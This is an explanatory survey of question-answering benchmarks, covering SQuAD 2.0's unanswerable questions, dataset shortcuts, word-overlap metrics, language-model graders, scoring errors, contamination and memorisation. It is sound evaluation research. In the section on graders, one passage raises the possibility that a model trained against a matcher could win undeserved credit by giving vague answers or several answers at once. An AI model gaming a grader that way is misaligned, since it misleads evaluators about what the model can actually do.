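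Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on paragraphs with such sentences, which raised its score on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. The retrained model scored only 39.2 when they put the sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different made-up answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual made-up answers.

### SQuAD 2.0 and questions without an answer

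Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, blamed these weaknesses partly on the guarantee that the passage contains an answer. For SQuAD 2.0, they added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, which the model has to recognise and leave unanswered. Crowdworkers wrote these questions while looking at the paragraph and its existing questions. Each question had to be about things in the paragraph, which had to contain a phrase that looked like an answer.

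One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The new question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. A model that looks for a legal title near "1937" will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

The next table shows how the questions in a sample of 100 came to have no answer.

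| Reason | What the paragraph says | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Opposite word | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Swapped name, number or date | A projection from the Third Assessment Report | What the fourth report projected | 21% |
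| Conflict with a stated fact | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers | What it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville and later returned | After which battle they left for good | 4% |
| Not mentioned | A 2011 study linked *Y. pestis* to the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| None: the paragraph does answer it | | | 7% |

Under both metrics, a model scores 1 on an unanswerable question if it returns nothing and 0 if it returns any answer. Unanswerable questions make up 48.9% of the test set, so a model that never answers scores 48.9%.

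The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. The 66.3 is 43% of the way from the score for never answering to the human score. About half of the model's wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the phrases that workers had marked as plausible. The workers' unanswerable questions were also harder for the model than two alternatives. On the development set, it scored 67.6 with the workers' questions, 83.0 with questions taken from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 with questions that a program made by swapping words.

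SQuAD 2.0 therefore removed the guarantee, but the way people wrote the new questions probably left other clues. They started from answerable questions and changed a detail, and in half of the sample the change was a negation, an opposite word or a swapped name, number or date. Words such as "never" and "unconditionally" may be more common in unanswerable questions, as "not" and "never" are in MNLI's contradictions. A model could also detect that "fourth" in the question doesn't match "Third" in the passage, and return no answer without understanding either sentence. The score of 89.6 on the program's word swaps suggests that trained models detect such mismatches easily. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not measure how well a model could identify unanswerable questions without seeing the passage, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

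### Passing the human score

By June 2018, two years after SQuAD's release, some systems had passed the human exact-match score on its first version, according to Rajpurkar and colleagues. That score, 82.3, was easier to beat than it sounds because it measures how often one worker highlighted exactly the same words as another. The human F1 was nine points higher, so much of the human shortfall came from disagreement about where a phrase should begin and end. A new worker has to guess where SQuAD's workers usually put those boundaries, but a model can learn this from 87,599 training examples.

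The human score on SQuAD 2.0 is harder to beat because it comes from a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question, but models have beaten it too. Sekharan and colleagues list IE-Net, a combination of several networks, as the best system on the official leaderboard, with an exact match of 90.9 and an F1 of 93.2, compared with 86.8 and 89.5 for people.

### Current language models on SQuAD 2.0

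In November 2026, Sekharan and colleagues published results for several language models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0's public development set, about half of them unanswerable. They tested three open models before and after training them on 87,000 SQuAD questions. The table leaves out one of the three, gpt-oss-20b, which also improved with training.

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Exact match | Unanswerable questions it answered |
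|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 56.9 | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 90.9 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 71.4 | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 94.2 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 85.2 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 86.7 | 11.3% |

Without any training on SQuAD, Claude and Gemini score about as high as people, but lower than Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model that was trained on it. Llama 3 8B is unlikely to read better than Claude Opus 4.6. Training on SQuAD taught the smaller model how long the dataset's answers are and when to return nothing, and both raise its exact match score.

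Most of Claude's errors support this. On questions that have a gold answer, Claude gave 888 answers that didn't match any. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, check these answers against the passages, and it found 95% of them complete and supported. When it compared them with the gold answers, it accepted only 35.5% as equivalent. It usually rejected the others because Claude's answer contained more or less information than the gold answer.

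The judge also accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers (about 90%) to questions that SQuAD 2.0 marks as unanswerable. The judge may be too lenient, but some of the labels are also wrong. If 7% of these questions do have an answer, as the sample of 100 suggested, there should be about 350 of them among the 5,010 in this test, which is close to the 385 that the judge accepted. However, 7 out of 100 is a rough estimate, and no person checked the judge's decisions. Llama 3.3 70B answered only 270 of the 5,010 after training, so it may have learned to return nothing on some questions that do have answers.

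Exact match can also rank models oddly. *Arctic-Extract Technical Report* (Chiliński, Ołtusek and Jaśkowski, 2025) reports a SQuAD 2.0 score of 70.3 for GPT-5 and 76.6 for Llama 3.1 405B, an older model. The gap of about six points could easily come from a difference in how closely the two models kept to short answers copied from the passage.

### Old shortcuts in newer tests

Many people still use models trained on SQuAD. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested five popular ones, which together had over 2.4 million downloads a month, and trained several more. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't. All the models relied on these shortcuts to some extent. RoBERTa-Large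 relied on them least, and was on average only about 3% less accurate on the questions a shortcut doesn't solve.

When trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, instead of SQuAD, the same network was about 15% less accurate where the shortcuts failed. Other datasets therefore contain the same shortcuts, and a good score on one of those datasets doesn't show that a model has stopped using the shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found almost no relationship between how models ranked on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and how much they relied on shortcuts.

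Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in prompted models. They took SQuAD paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors had since rewritten but that still contained the answer, and measured how similar each was, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the article in a model's training text. For every 0.1 drop in similarity, the models' accuracy fell by an average of about eight points on SQuAD 2.0, but only about two on HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages. People's accuracy did not fall consistently as similarity dropped, so the rewritten paragraphs were still readable. Wu and colleagues suspect that SQuAD questions depend more on surface wording, which editing changes. The eight models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

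## Free-form answers and the scoring of model output

A benchmark that lets the model write its own answers can include questions that a span benchmark has to leave out, such as how to remove a rusted screw or what an author was hinting at. A benchmark with thousands of these questions needs a program to score the answers, and the program has to handle correct answers that nobody wrote down in advance. For years, the usual method was to count the words that the model's answer shared with a gold answer.

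### Where the gold answers come from

In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could not answer from a single sentence. They collected 1,567 books and film scripts and matched each with a Wikipedia plot summary. Crowdworkers saw only the summary and wrote questions as if for students who had read the whole work. They had to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying. Other workers then wrote a second gold answer to each question. The answers average just under five tokens.

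One question about the film *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana, and the gold answer is "her son". The summary mentions that Dana has had a son, Oscar. A reader of the script has to infer this from a scene in which a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there". A model can be tested on either the summary or the full text, which averages about 60,000 tokens.

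*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) started from about a million questions that people had typed into Bing. For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages from the web. A paid editor read them and wrote an answer, or marked the question as unanswerable. Some questions have several gold answers and some have none, but the average is about one. A second editor rewrote some of the answers that were ungrammatical, copied from a passage or unclear on their own. For example, the answer to the query "tablespoon in cup" changed from "16" to "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup."

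MS MARCO's first editors were free to copy from the passages, and Kočiský and colleagues complain that many of their answers are short spans taken word for word. This may be why surveys disagree about whether MS MARCO is a span dataset or a free-form one. Weissenborn and colleagues entered a model that could only copy spans, and it scored 33.7 on one of the official metrics when the best single system they list scored 40.7.

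In *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) deliberately restricted the wording of answers. They paired crowdworkers to hold a conversation about a passage. One worker asked questions, and the other highlighted the evidence for each answer in the passage. The highlighted words appeared automatically in the answer box, where the worker edited them into a natural reply. In one conversation, about an old woman's birthday, the question "How many?" refers to her visitors. The answer is "Three", which does not appear in the highlighted sentences because they only name the visitors.

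Such answers are rare. Two thirds of CoQA's answers occur in the passage, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. In a sample of the rest, 79% were "yes" or "no", 14% were spans with small changes for fluency, and only 5% were counts like "Three".

Every development and test question in CoQA has four gold answers. Three come from workers who had to guess the original answer and then saw it before the next question. Reddy and colleagues did this to keep the conversations coherent, since a different answer could make the next question pointless. In a pilot, it also raised the human score by 5.4 points, so the human score partly measures how well people can predict someone else's wording.

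### Counting shared words

CoQA uses the same word-overlap F1 as SQuAD. NarrativeQA and MS MARCO use metrics developed for machine translation and summarisation. BLEU-1 is the share of the model's words that also occur in a gold answer. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, and both versions penalise answers that are too short. METEOR, which NarrativeQA also uses, gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

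ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the model's answer has m words and the gold answer has g, then, with equal weight on precision and recall,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + g).

This is F1 with the added condition that the shared words come in the same order. The table applies the formula to four possible answers about Oscar, with "her son" as the only gold answer.

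| Model's answer | Right? | L | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her son | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Oscar is her son | Yes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Dana is his mother | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| her sister's son | No | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The wrong answer scores higher than two of the correct ones. This can also happen when the gold answer is a full sentence. If the gold answer is "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup", a model that correctly writes "16" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.25, while one that incorrectly writes "There are 8 tablespoons in a cup" gets 0.86.

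More gold answers help only if one of them uses the same words as the model's answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison that included NarrativeQA, quotes the question "Who is Mark Hunter?" The two gold answers are "A loner and outsider student with a radio station" and "He is a high school student in Phoenix." Both are right, but they share only the words "a" and "student", so either one scores 0.24 against the other.

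Kočiský and colleagues measured human performance on NarrativeQA by scoring one gold answer against the other, which gave a ROUGE-L of only 57.0. A program that looked up the gold answer and copied the most similar stretch of the summary reached 59.9, though it had a slight advantage because its output was scored against both gold answers. A model could therefore pass the human score without answering better than people do.

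At the bottom of the scale, a model that saw only the questions scored 13.2. The best model that read excerpts from the full stories scored 14.0, so a model could get nearly the same score without reading any of the story.

People did much better on CoQA, with an F1 of 88.8, because the workers kept to the wording of the passage and there were more gold answers to match. When CoQA was released, the best model scored 65.4. The following year, *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) reported a score of 90.7 for a combination of several models.

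### Paragraph-length answers

Word overlap becomes even less informative as answers get longer. ELI5 is a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people reply in whole paragraphs. It has no fixed passages, so a system usually searches Wikipedia for relevant paragraphs before writing its answer. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public leaderboard, then replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones. Its ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2.

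The two sets of answers deserved similar ROUGE-L scores. When people compared them, they preferred the answers generated with relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and those generated with random paragraphs 33% of the time, with the rest ties. The system was apparently ignoring the paragraphs it retrieved. It could often do without them because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set.

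Other results do count against ROUGE-L. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two published systems (16.1 and 18.5). Krishna and colleagues also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. These answers averaged 21.2, about three points below the system, yet people preferred them to the system's answers by 68% to 14%. One of the system's answers explained the colour of most boats partly by an "airbreathing function".

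Grading by people is difficult too. Most of the graders were computer science students, who often didn't know the subject and needed about two minutes for each pair of answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields instead, and found no automatic metric that predicted which answers the experts would prefer.

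### Cleaning NarrativeQA and testing its metrics

Low scores on NarrativeQA could come from hard questions, bad metrics or faulty items. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) tried to separate these causes. They kept only the books in the test set and found that eight of the 177 had a summary that didn't match the text, which made their questions unanswerable. They removed these eight, along with plays and texts that don't tell a story, which left 138 books.

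They then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, check every question and gold answer against the summary and correct the faulty ones. One question asks how a character called Zuleika chooses to leave Oxford after many of the students have died. One of its gold answers was "All of the undergraduate students", which Claude changed to "She orders a special train to Cambridge." In all, Claude changed 38% of the 4,223 items. The share with real faults must be lower, because many of the changes only polished wording that human annotators had accepted.

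Bonomo and colleagues also tested whether the metrics rank models as people do. Seven models answered 500 questions from each version of the dataset, and two of the researchers graded every answer from 1 to 5. Kendall's τ measures how closely a metric's ranking of the models matches the human ranking. It is the number of model pairs that the two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total of 21 pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

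They also included three language models as graders, once with only the gold answers and once with the book's summary as well.

| Metric or grader | NarrativeQA, gold answers | NarrativeQA, with summary | LiteraryQA, gold answers | LiteraryQA, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | | 0.06 | |
| METEOR | 0.15 | | 0.44 | |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
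| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On the cleaned set, ROUGE-L agreed with people on about 11 of the 21 pairs, no better than chance. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, agreed on about 18 when it had the summary. The comparison covers only seven models, so the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.24 to 0.39 for ROUGE-L and from 0.33 to 0.98 for Prometheus.

For the same reason, the table is weak evidence that the cleaning helped. Scores from METEOR and Prometheus matched human judgments much better on the cleaned questions, but scores from GPT-4.1 without the summary and Claude with it matched them slightly less well.

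NExtLong-8B had the highest ROUGE-L of the seven models (41.6) but the lowest grade from Prometheus (2.84 out of 5). Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest grade (3.30) and the second-lowest ROUGE-L (25.3). Answer length probably explains the disagreement. NExtLong matched a gold answer exactly on 20% of the questions and Haiku on 4%, so NExtLong probably wrote short phrases like the gold answers, and Haiku wrote more. ROUGE-L fell as Haiku's answers differed more in length from the gold answers, but the Prometheus grades stayed fairly steady.

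Researchers have only partly moved from word-overlap metrics to scoring by language models. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) still scores NarrativeQA by ROUGE-L, but *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) uses a language model to compare each answer about a film script with the gold answer five times.

### Judging an answer and matching it

A language model can grade an answer as a judge or as a matcher. A judge receives only the question and the answer, so it usually must be able to solve the question itself to check whether the answer is right. A matcher also receives the gold answer and only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

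Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or formulas. A rule-based program can recognise equivalent answers of this kind and so determine which are correct. The researchers gave the hardest problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and scored its answers in several ways. The table gives each method's agreement with the program as Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

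| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 matches the answer to the gold answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the answer to the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without a gold answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model must accept the right option and reject each wrong one separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks from the options | 0.26 |
| The option whose text the tested model finds most probable counts as its choice | 0.07 |

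Access to the gold answer mattered more than the size of the grader. DeepSeek v3 has about 400 times as many parameters as Qwen3 1.7B, but it did far worse as a judge without the gold answer than Qwen3 1.7B did as a matcher with it.

The 0.26 for multiple choice reflects a difference between the tasks, not errors in marking, since a program can compare letters perfectly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer on its own. Checking each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the agreement was only 0.43, so the two methods often marked different problems as correct. A benchmark's average can therefore be nearly right even when many individual answers are misjudged.

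No rule-based program exists to check answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues had two people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used as a matcher, agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Models used as judges did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted a wrong answer.

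Switching from multiple choice to written answers also changed the model rankings, with GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and some openly available models, such as R1-Distill Llama 70B, moving down. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by over 20%, and the best model tested reached 60%. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

### When the gold answer is too narrow

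Chandak and colleagues kept only the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions that have a single right answer and make sense without their options, which ruled out more than half. Neither benchmark has passages. Questions about stories would probably be ruled out even more often, since a character can have several reasons for an action and a reader can describe each in many ways.

The LiteraryQA results fit this. All three graders agreed more closely with people when they had the summary as well as the gold answers, because they could then accept correct answers that were missing from the gold answers. Similarly, the grader that checked Claude's mismatched SQuAD answers accepted far more of them when judging them against the passage than against the gold answers.

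Gold answers can still be flawed after a dataset is cleaned. *LitSeg* (2026), a paper on splitting novels into passages, tested its method on LiteraryQA and a similar dataset, GutenQA. A manual audit of these benchmarks found gold answers that were incomplete or too narrow, and some that took a passage literally when it was not meant literally.

For a reading test, the grader should normally be given the passage as well as the gold answer. But the grader must then read the passage correctly. If it misreads the passage in the same way as the model it is grading, it will accept the wrong answer, and only a human check would reveal the error. Asking the same grader five times, as in *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, evens out random variation but does not correct an error the grader makes every time.

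Graders may also favour some models over others. Earlier work found that judges give higher scores to answers from their own model family. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of this in three matchers, whose rankings were nearly the same. They did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit from a matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Training a model to do well under such a grader might encourage these answers, so Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice results.

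### Reading a choice off a language model

Multiple-choice questions don't need graders, but an evaluation still needs a way to determine which option a language model has chosen. One way is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, without showing it the list of options. *OLMES* calls this the cloze formulation. In the multiple-choice formulation, the model sees the options, and the evaluation compares the probabilities of their letters. A program can also let the model write freely and search the text for its choice.

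The cloze formulation can fail because a right answer competes with other ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a model answering the Belebele question about what insects gain by folding back their wings gives "places to hide" a probability of 0.3, "food supply" 0.002 and "hiding spaces" 0.001. Its most probable answer is correct, but "places to hide" is not an option, so the program records "food supply". Longer options also tend to have lower probabilities, since each further token multiplies the total by a number below one. Programs usually correct for length, but not for competing wordings. The method also does not let a model reason in writing before it answers, which Chandak and colleagues suggest as a reason for the agreement of only 0.07 on MATH.

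Scoring the letters of the answer options avoids having different wordings compete for probability, but it requires the model to connect each letter with its option. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where GPT-3 gave A the highest probability in both orderings of the same list of options. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a model's most probable first letter can differ from the answer it goes on to write, even when the prompt tells it to start with a letter.

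The size of such effects depends on the benchmark and the model. For *FIN-bench-v2*, a collection of Finnish tests, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) ran four models with both formulations, writing five versions of the prompt for each formulation. On Belebele, the two formulations gave similar results on average. The wording of the multiple-choice prompt mattered far more, although the five versions meant roughly the same thing. The models averaged about 0.37 with one version and 0.57 with another, or 16% and 43% after correcting for guessing.

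On other tests the formulation had a large effect, but its direction varied. Showing the options raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.57 to 0.70 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but lowered that of Poro 34B, a Finnish model, from 0.87 to 0.53 on analogies. On GoldenSwag, all four models scored above 0.60 with the cloze formulation and close to chance with visible options. When given one solved example, three of the four did at least as well with visible options as without, so their earlier low scores were probably due to the format rather than the texts.

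Including an example in the prompt also changed scores for written answers. On a Finnish version of SQuAD, Llama Poro 2 70B had the best F1 without an example, 0.31, compared with 0.29 for Gemma 3 and 0.25 for Llama 4 Scout. With one example, Gemma and Scout rose to about 0.59 and Poro fell to 0.16, though the example is unlikely to have changed how well any of them could read.

### When the program reads the wrong token

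Guo and colleagues studied a less visible failure, using exam questions from RACE. A model summarised each passage in a note of at most 32 words, then answered the question from the note alone. It also had to forecast how many of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly, choosing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The forecasting prompt quoted the whole exam question, including the instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

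In one case, Qwen3-4B gave almost all of its first-token probability to "A" and about five trillionths to the five permitted numbers combined. When the model wrote freely, it answered the exam question with "A" and then gave its forecast, "50". The scoring program used only the first-token probabilities of the five numbers. It scaled them up until they added to one, which produced a forecast that looked normal.

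Guo and colleagues measured how often these forecasts were higher for a question the reader got right than for one it got wrong, counting ties as half. The average for three Qwen3 models was 0.49, no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. When they began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, the average rose to 0.62 with the same models, permitted numbers and calculation. Deleting the quoted instruction about A, B, C and D also stopped the Qwen3 models from starting with a letter.

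The experiment does not show that published RACE accuracies are wrong, since an ordinary RACE prompt has only one question to answer. Model graders are at greater risk of answering the wrong question, because their prompts usually quote the question given to the tested model. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 grader set-ups in OpenCompass, a software package for testing language models, quote a question with lettered options and count the grader's first "A" or "B" as its verdict. A grader that begins by answering the quoted question could pass or fail the tested model by accident.

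Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before scaling it up. A total below one half is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In another test, the words "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet comparing their probabilities still predicted fairly well whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct.

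## Where the passage comes from, and what the model already knows

Even when the scoring works, a correct answer doesn't show that the model got it from the passage, because the model may have learned it in training. How likely this is depends largely on where the benchmark's builders found their texts.

Wikipedia is the most common source of passages. Dzendzik and colleagues found that 23 of the 60 datasets they surveyed use it, and eight of those 23 combine it with other material. According to their lists, nine datasets draw on examinations or science-exam material, seven on news, at least seven on books and five on medical texts, with some overlap. Others use film scripts, product reviews, blogs, recipes or legal websites.

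### What the source determines

Dzendzik and colleagues ran language-detection software over the datasets and looked at the words it flagged as non-English. In HotpotQA and WikiHop, both based on Wikipedia, 70–75% of these words were names. In AmazonQA, which uses product reviews, 67% were misspellings or words the software had split wrongly. Names make it easier to answer from memory, because a model can connect a rare name with facts it learned in training, while a customer review gives it little to recall. By contrast, bAbI's sentences come from a program. The dataset has 40,000 questions but only 152 distinct words, so it hardly tests vocabulary.

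The median dataset has passages of 329 tokens, but seven datasets with very long passages raise the mean to 1,250. A Wikipedia paragraph or an exam text is usually a few hundred tokens long, while a whole book or film script in NarrativeQA is about 60,000.

The source also affects whether a model has already been trained on the text. Because developers train language models on Wikipedia, Dzendzik and colleagues advise builders of new datasets to use other sources. Exam texts are often online, sometimes with their answers. Old novels are free to download, and many summaries of them are online. Even stories written for a benchmark can end up in training data once the benchmark is published, and MCTest was published in 2013.

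Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, measured this exposure by searching large collections of web text. They cut each test passage into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the passage as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the collection. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection for training language models, they found that 40.1% of sampled SQuAD passages and 18.4% of sampled CoQA passages were contaminated.

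The results vary greatly between collections. One web crawl from early 2025 contained 2.7% of the SQuAD passages, and another from a few weeks later contained 33.0%. A low figure is only weak evidence that a text is new to a model, because the search misses any piece in which even one character has changed. Xu and colleagues searched only for the passages in these two benchmarks, so the figures don't measure how often the questions and gold answers were online too.

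### Three ways to answer without reading

The SQuAD paragraph on precipitation can illustrate what a model might already have:

- **General knowledge.** A model can know that gravity makes rain fall without having seen the paragraph.
- **Memory of the source text.** A model trained on the Wikipedia article may remember that its list of forms of precipitation includes graupel.
- **Memory of the item.** A model trained on SQuAD itself may remember that the gold answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

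General knowledge raises scores when the passage matches real-world facts, but helps little with questions about an invented character. Researchers usually test for its effect by withholding the passage, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with the biomedical questions of BioASQ. However, this test can't separate general knowledge from memory of the passage or the benchmark, because a model that answers "graupel" without the paragraph may have been trained on the Wikipedia article, SQuAD or a book on weather.

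Remembering the source text also helps a model answer questions about obscure details. It may help even when the model reads the passage, because familiar text could be easier to follow. Researchers can detect the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on old texts with its accuracy on new or altered ones. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as Wikipedia paragraphs diverge from the version in the training text, which suggests that the effect can be large.

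A model that has memorised a benchmark can give the gold answer to any question, even when that answer is wrong. It can therefore score above the ceiling for a careful reader, which Chen, Bolton and Manning put at about 75% for the CNN cloze items.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested for this kind of memory in three ways on MMLU, the set of exam questions without passages. A web search found 13.8% of 513 questions online with their answers. Six models averaged 61.5% on a separate set of 100 questions, and 54.5% after GPT-4o reworded them to describe the key subject instead of naming it. In the third test, the models had to restore either a hidden wrong option or a missing word from the question. They restored the option word for word in 14.2% of cases on average, and the missing word in 47.4%.

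Reddy M and Karmakar go too far in concluding that the models had memorised most of the questions. They set the chance of restoring a missing word at almost zero, but readers can often restore words in texts they have never seen, which is why cloze tests exist. A hidden option can also be predictable. If the first three are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. Running the same test on newly written questions would provide a fairer baseline. GPT-4o wrote the reworded versions and was the only one of the six models whose score did not fall on them. The others may have lost points because GPT-4o's wording was unclear or changed the question.

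### Passages that contradict the facts

If a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer shows which of the two it used. For *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the answer throughout a passage with another name, date or number. For example, one question is whom the US fought in World War I. In the edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, so the gold answer becomes "Taiwan".

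Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, then gave it the edited one. They calculated a memorisation ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions with the original, 50 with the substitute and 30 with something else, M is 20/70, or 29%.

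They trained T5, a model that writes its answers, on Natural Questions. M was 29.5% on the training questions. On new questions, it was 27.1% when the answer had occurred in training and 1.5% when it had not. T5 was therefore mostly repeating answers from the benchmark's training set, and relied much less on general knowledge from its earlier training. Larger versions repeated answers more often. When the answers had occurred in training, M rose from under 15% for the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

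A model that can only copy spans cannot answer "Germany" if the word is no longer in the passage, so its M was close to zero. But at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. T5 also gave answers like this. When a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", T5 answered "the oiled bird".

Adding edited passages to the training set lowered M to 1.9% on the new questions with familiar answers. It also raised exact match from 21.4 to 25.8 on unedited passages from NewsQA, which T5 had not trained on. T5 had apparently learned to rely more on the passage in general.

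The edited passages are a slightly worse test than the originals. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, graders picked the intended answer in 82% of edited items and 91% of original ones. A model may also reasonably disregard a passage about a war with Taiwan in 1917, especially if the question comes without an instruction to answer from the passage alone.

*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes two responses to this work. In 2022, Chen and co-authors found that models rely almost entirely on the passages when a good search system supplies several of them. In 2023, Xie and co-authors suggested that language models are less likely to rely on passages with swapped names because the names no longer fit the rest of the text. They instead used language models to write coherent false passages, and found that models still tended to give the answer learned in training when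 the input contained evidence for both that answer and the false one.

Researchers still use the edited passages from 2021. *Accept or Repair* (2026), a paper on making models follow the passage, tests six models on them and on the unedited originals. Both tests are necessary because a method that makes a model accept false passages could also make it worse at reading true ones.

### Replacing every name

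When only the answer is changed, the passage still names the United States and 1917, which may lead a model to the real answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the other details as well. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions on each with the help of a language model. They made ten versions of each text with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent, so if the original mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers must also add up.

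The table gives accuracy for five of the nine models tested. Its last column shows how often a wrong answer to a reasoning question about an invented text repeated the answer from the real text.

| Model | Real text | Invented text | Difference | Errors repeating the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 1.2% |
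| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 3.2% |

Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase even though the differences in score look small. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented texts, and Claude's score fell by 7.8 points. On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same, only three models did significantly worse. So unfamiliar names don't seem to make the whole text much harder for most models.

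Tighidet and colleagues infer from the last column that models rarely recall a stored answer instead of reasoning. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a passage about an invented space program, with invented astronauts and dates, may contain nothing to trigger recall of Apollo. The model would then be unlikely to give the Apollo answer by mistake, even if it had recalled that answer when it read the real text.

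In another experiment, they varied the share of names and numbers they replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. The remaining real names probably led the model to recall facts that no longer held in the edited text.

### Novels that the model has not read

When a passage comes from new fiction, a model can't answer from general knowledge or memory, and the text doesn't need editing. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) recruited readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims about the same point in the plot, one true and one false. For the RACE story about Alice, a pair might be "Alice returned the letter because she already knew its message" and "Alice returned the letter because she couldn't pay." The resulting benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, 63 of them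 published in 2023 or 2024, with an average length of 127,000 tokens per book.

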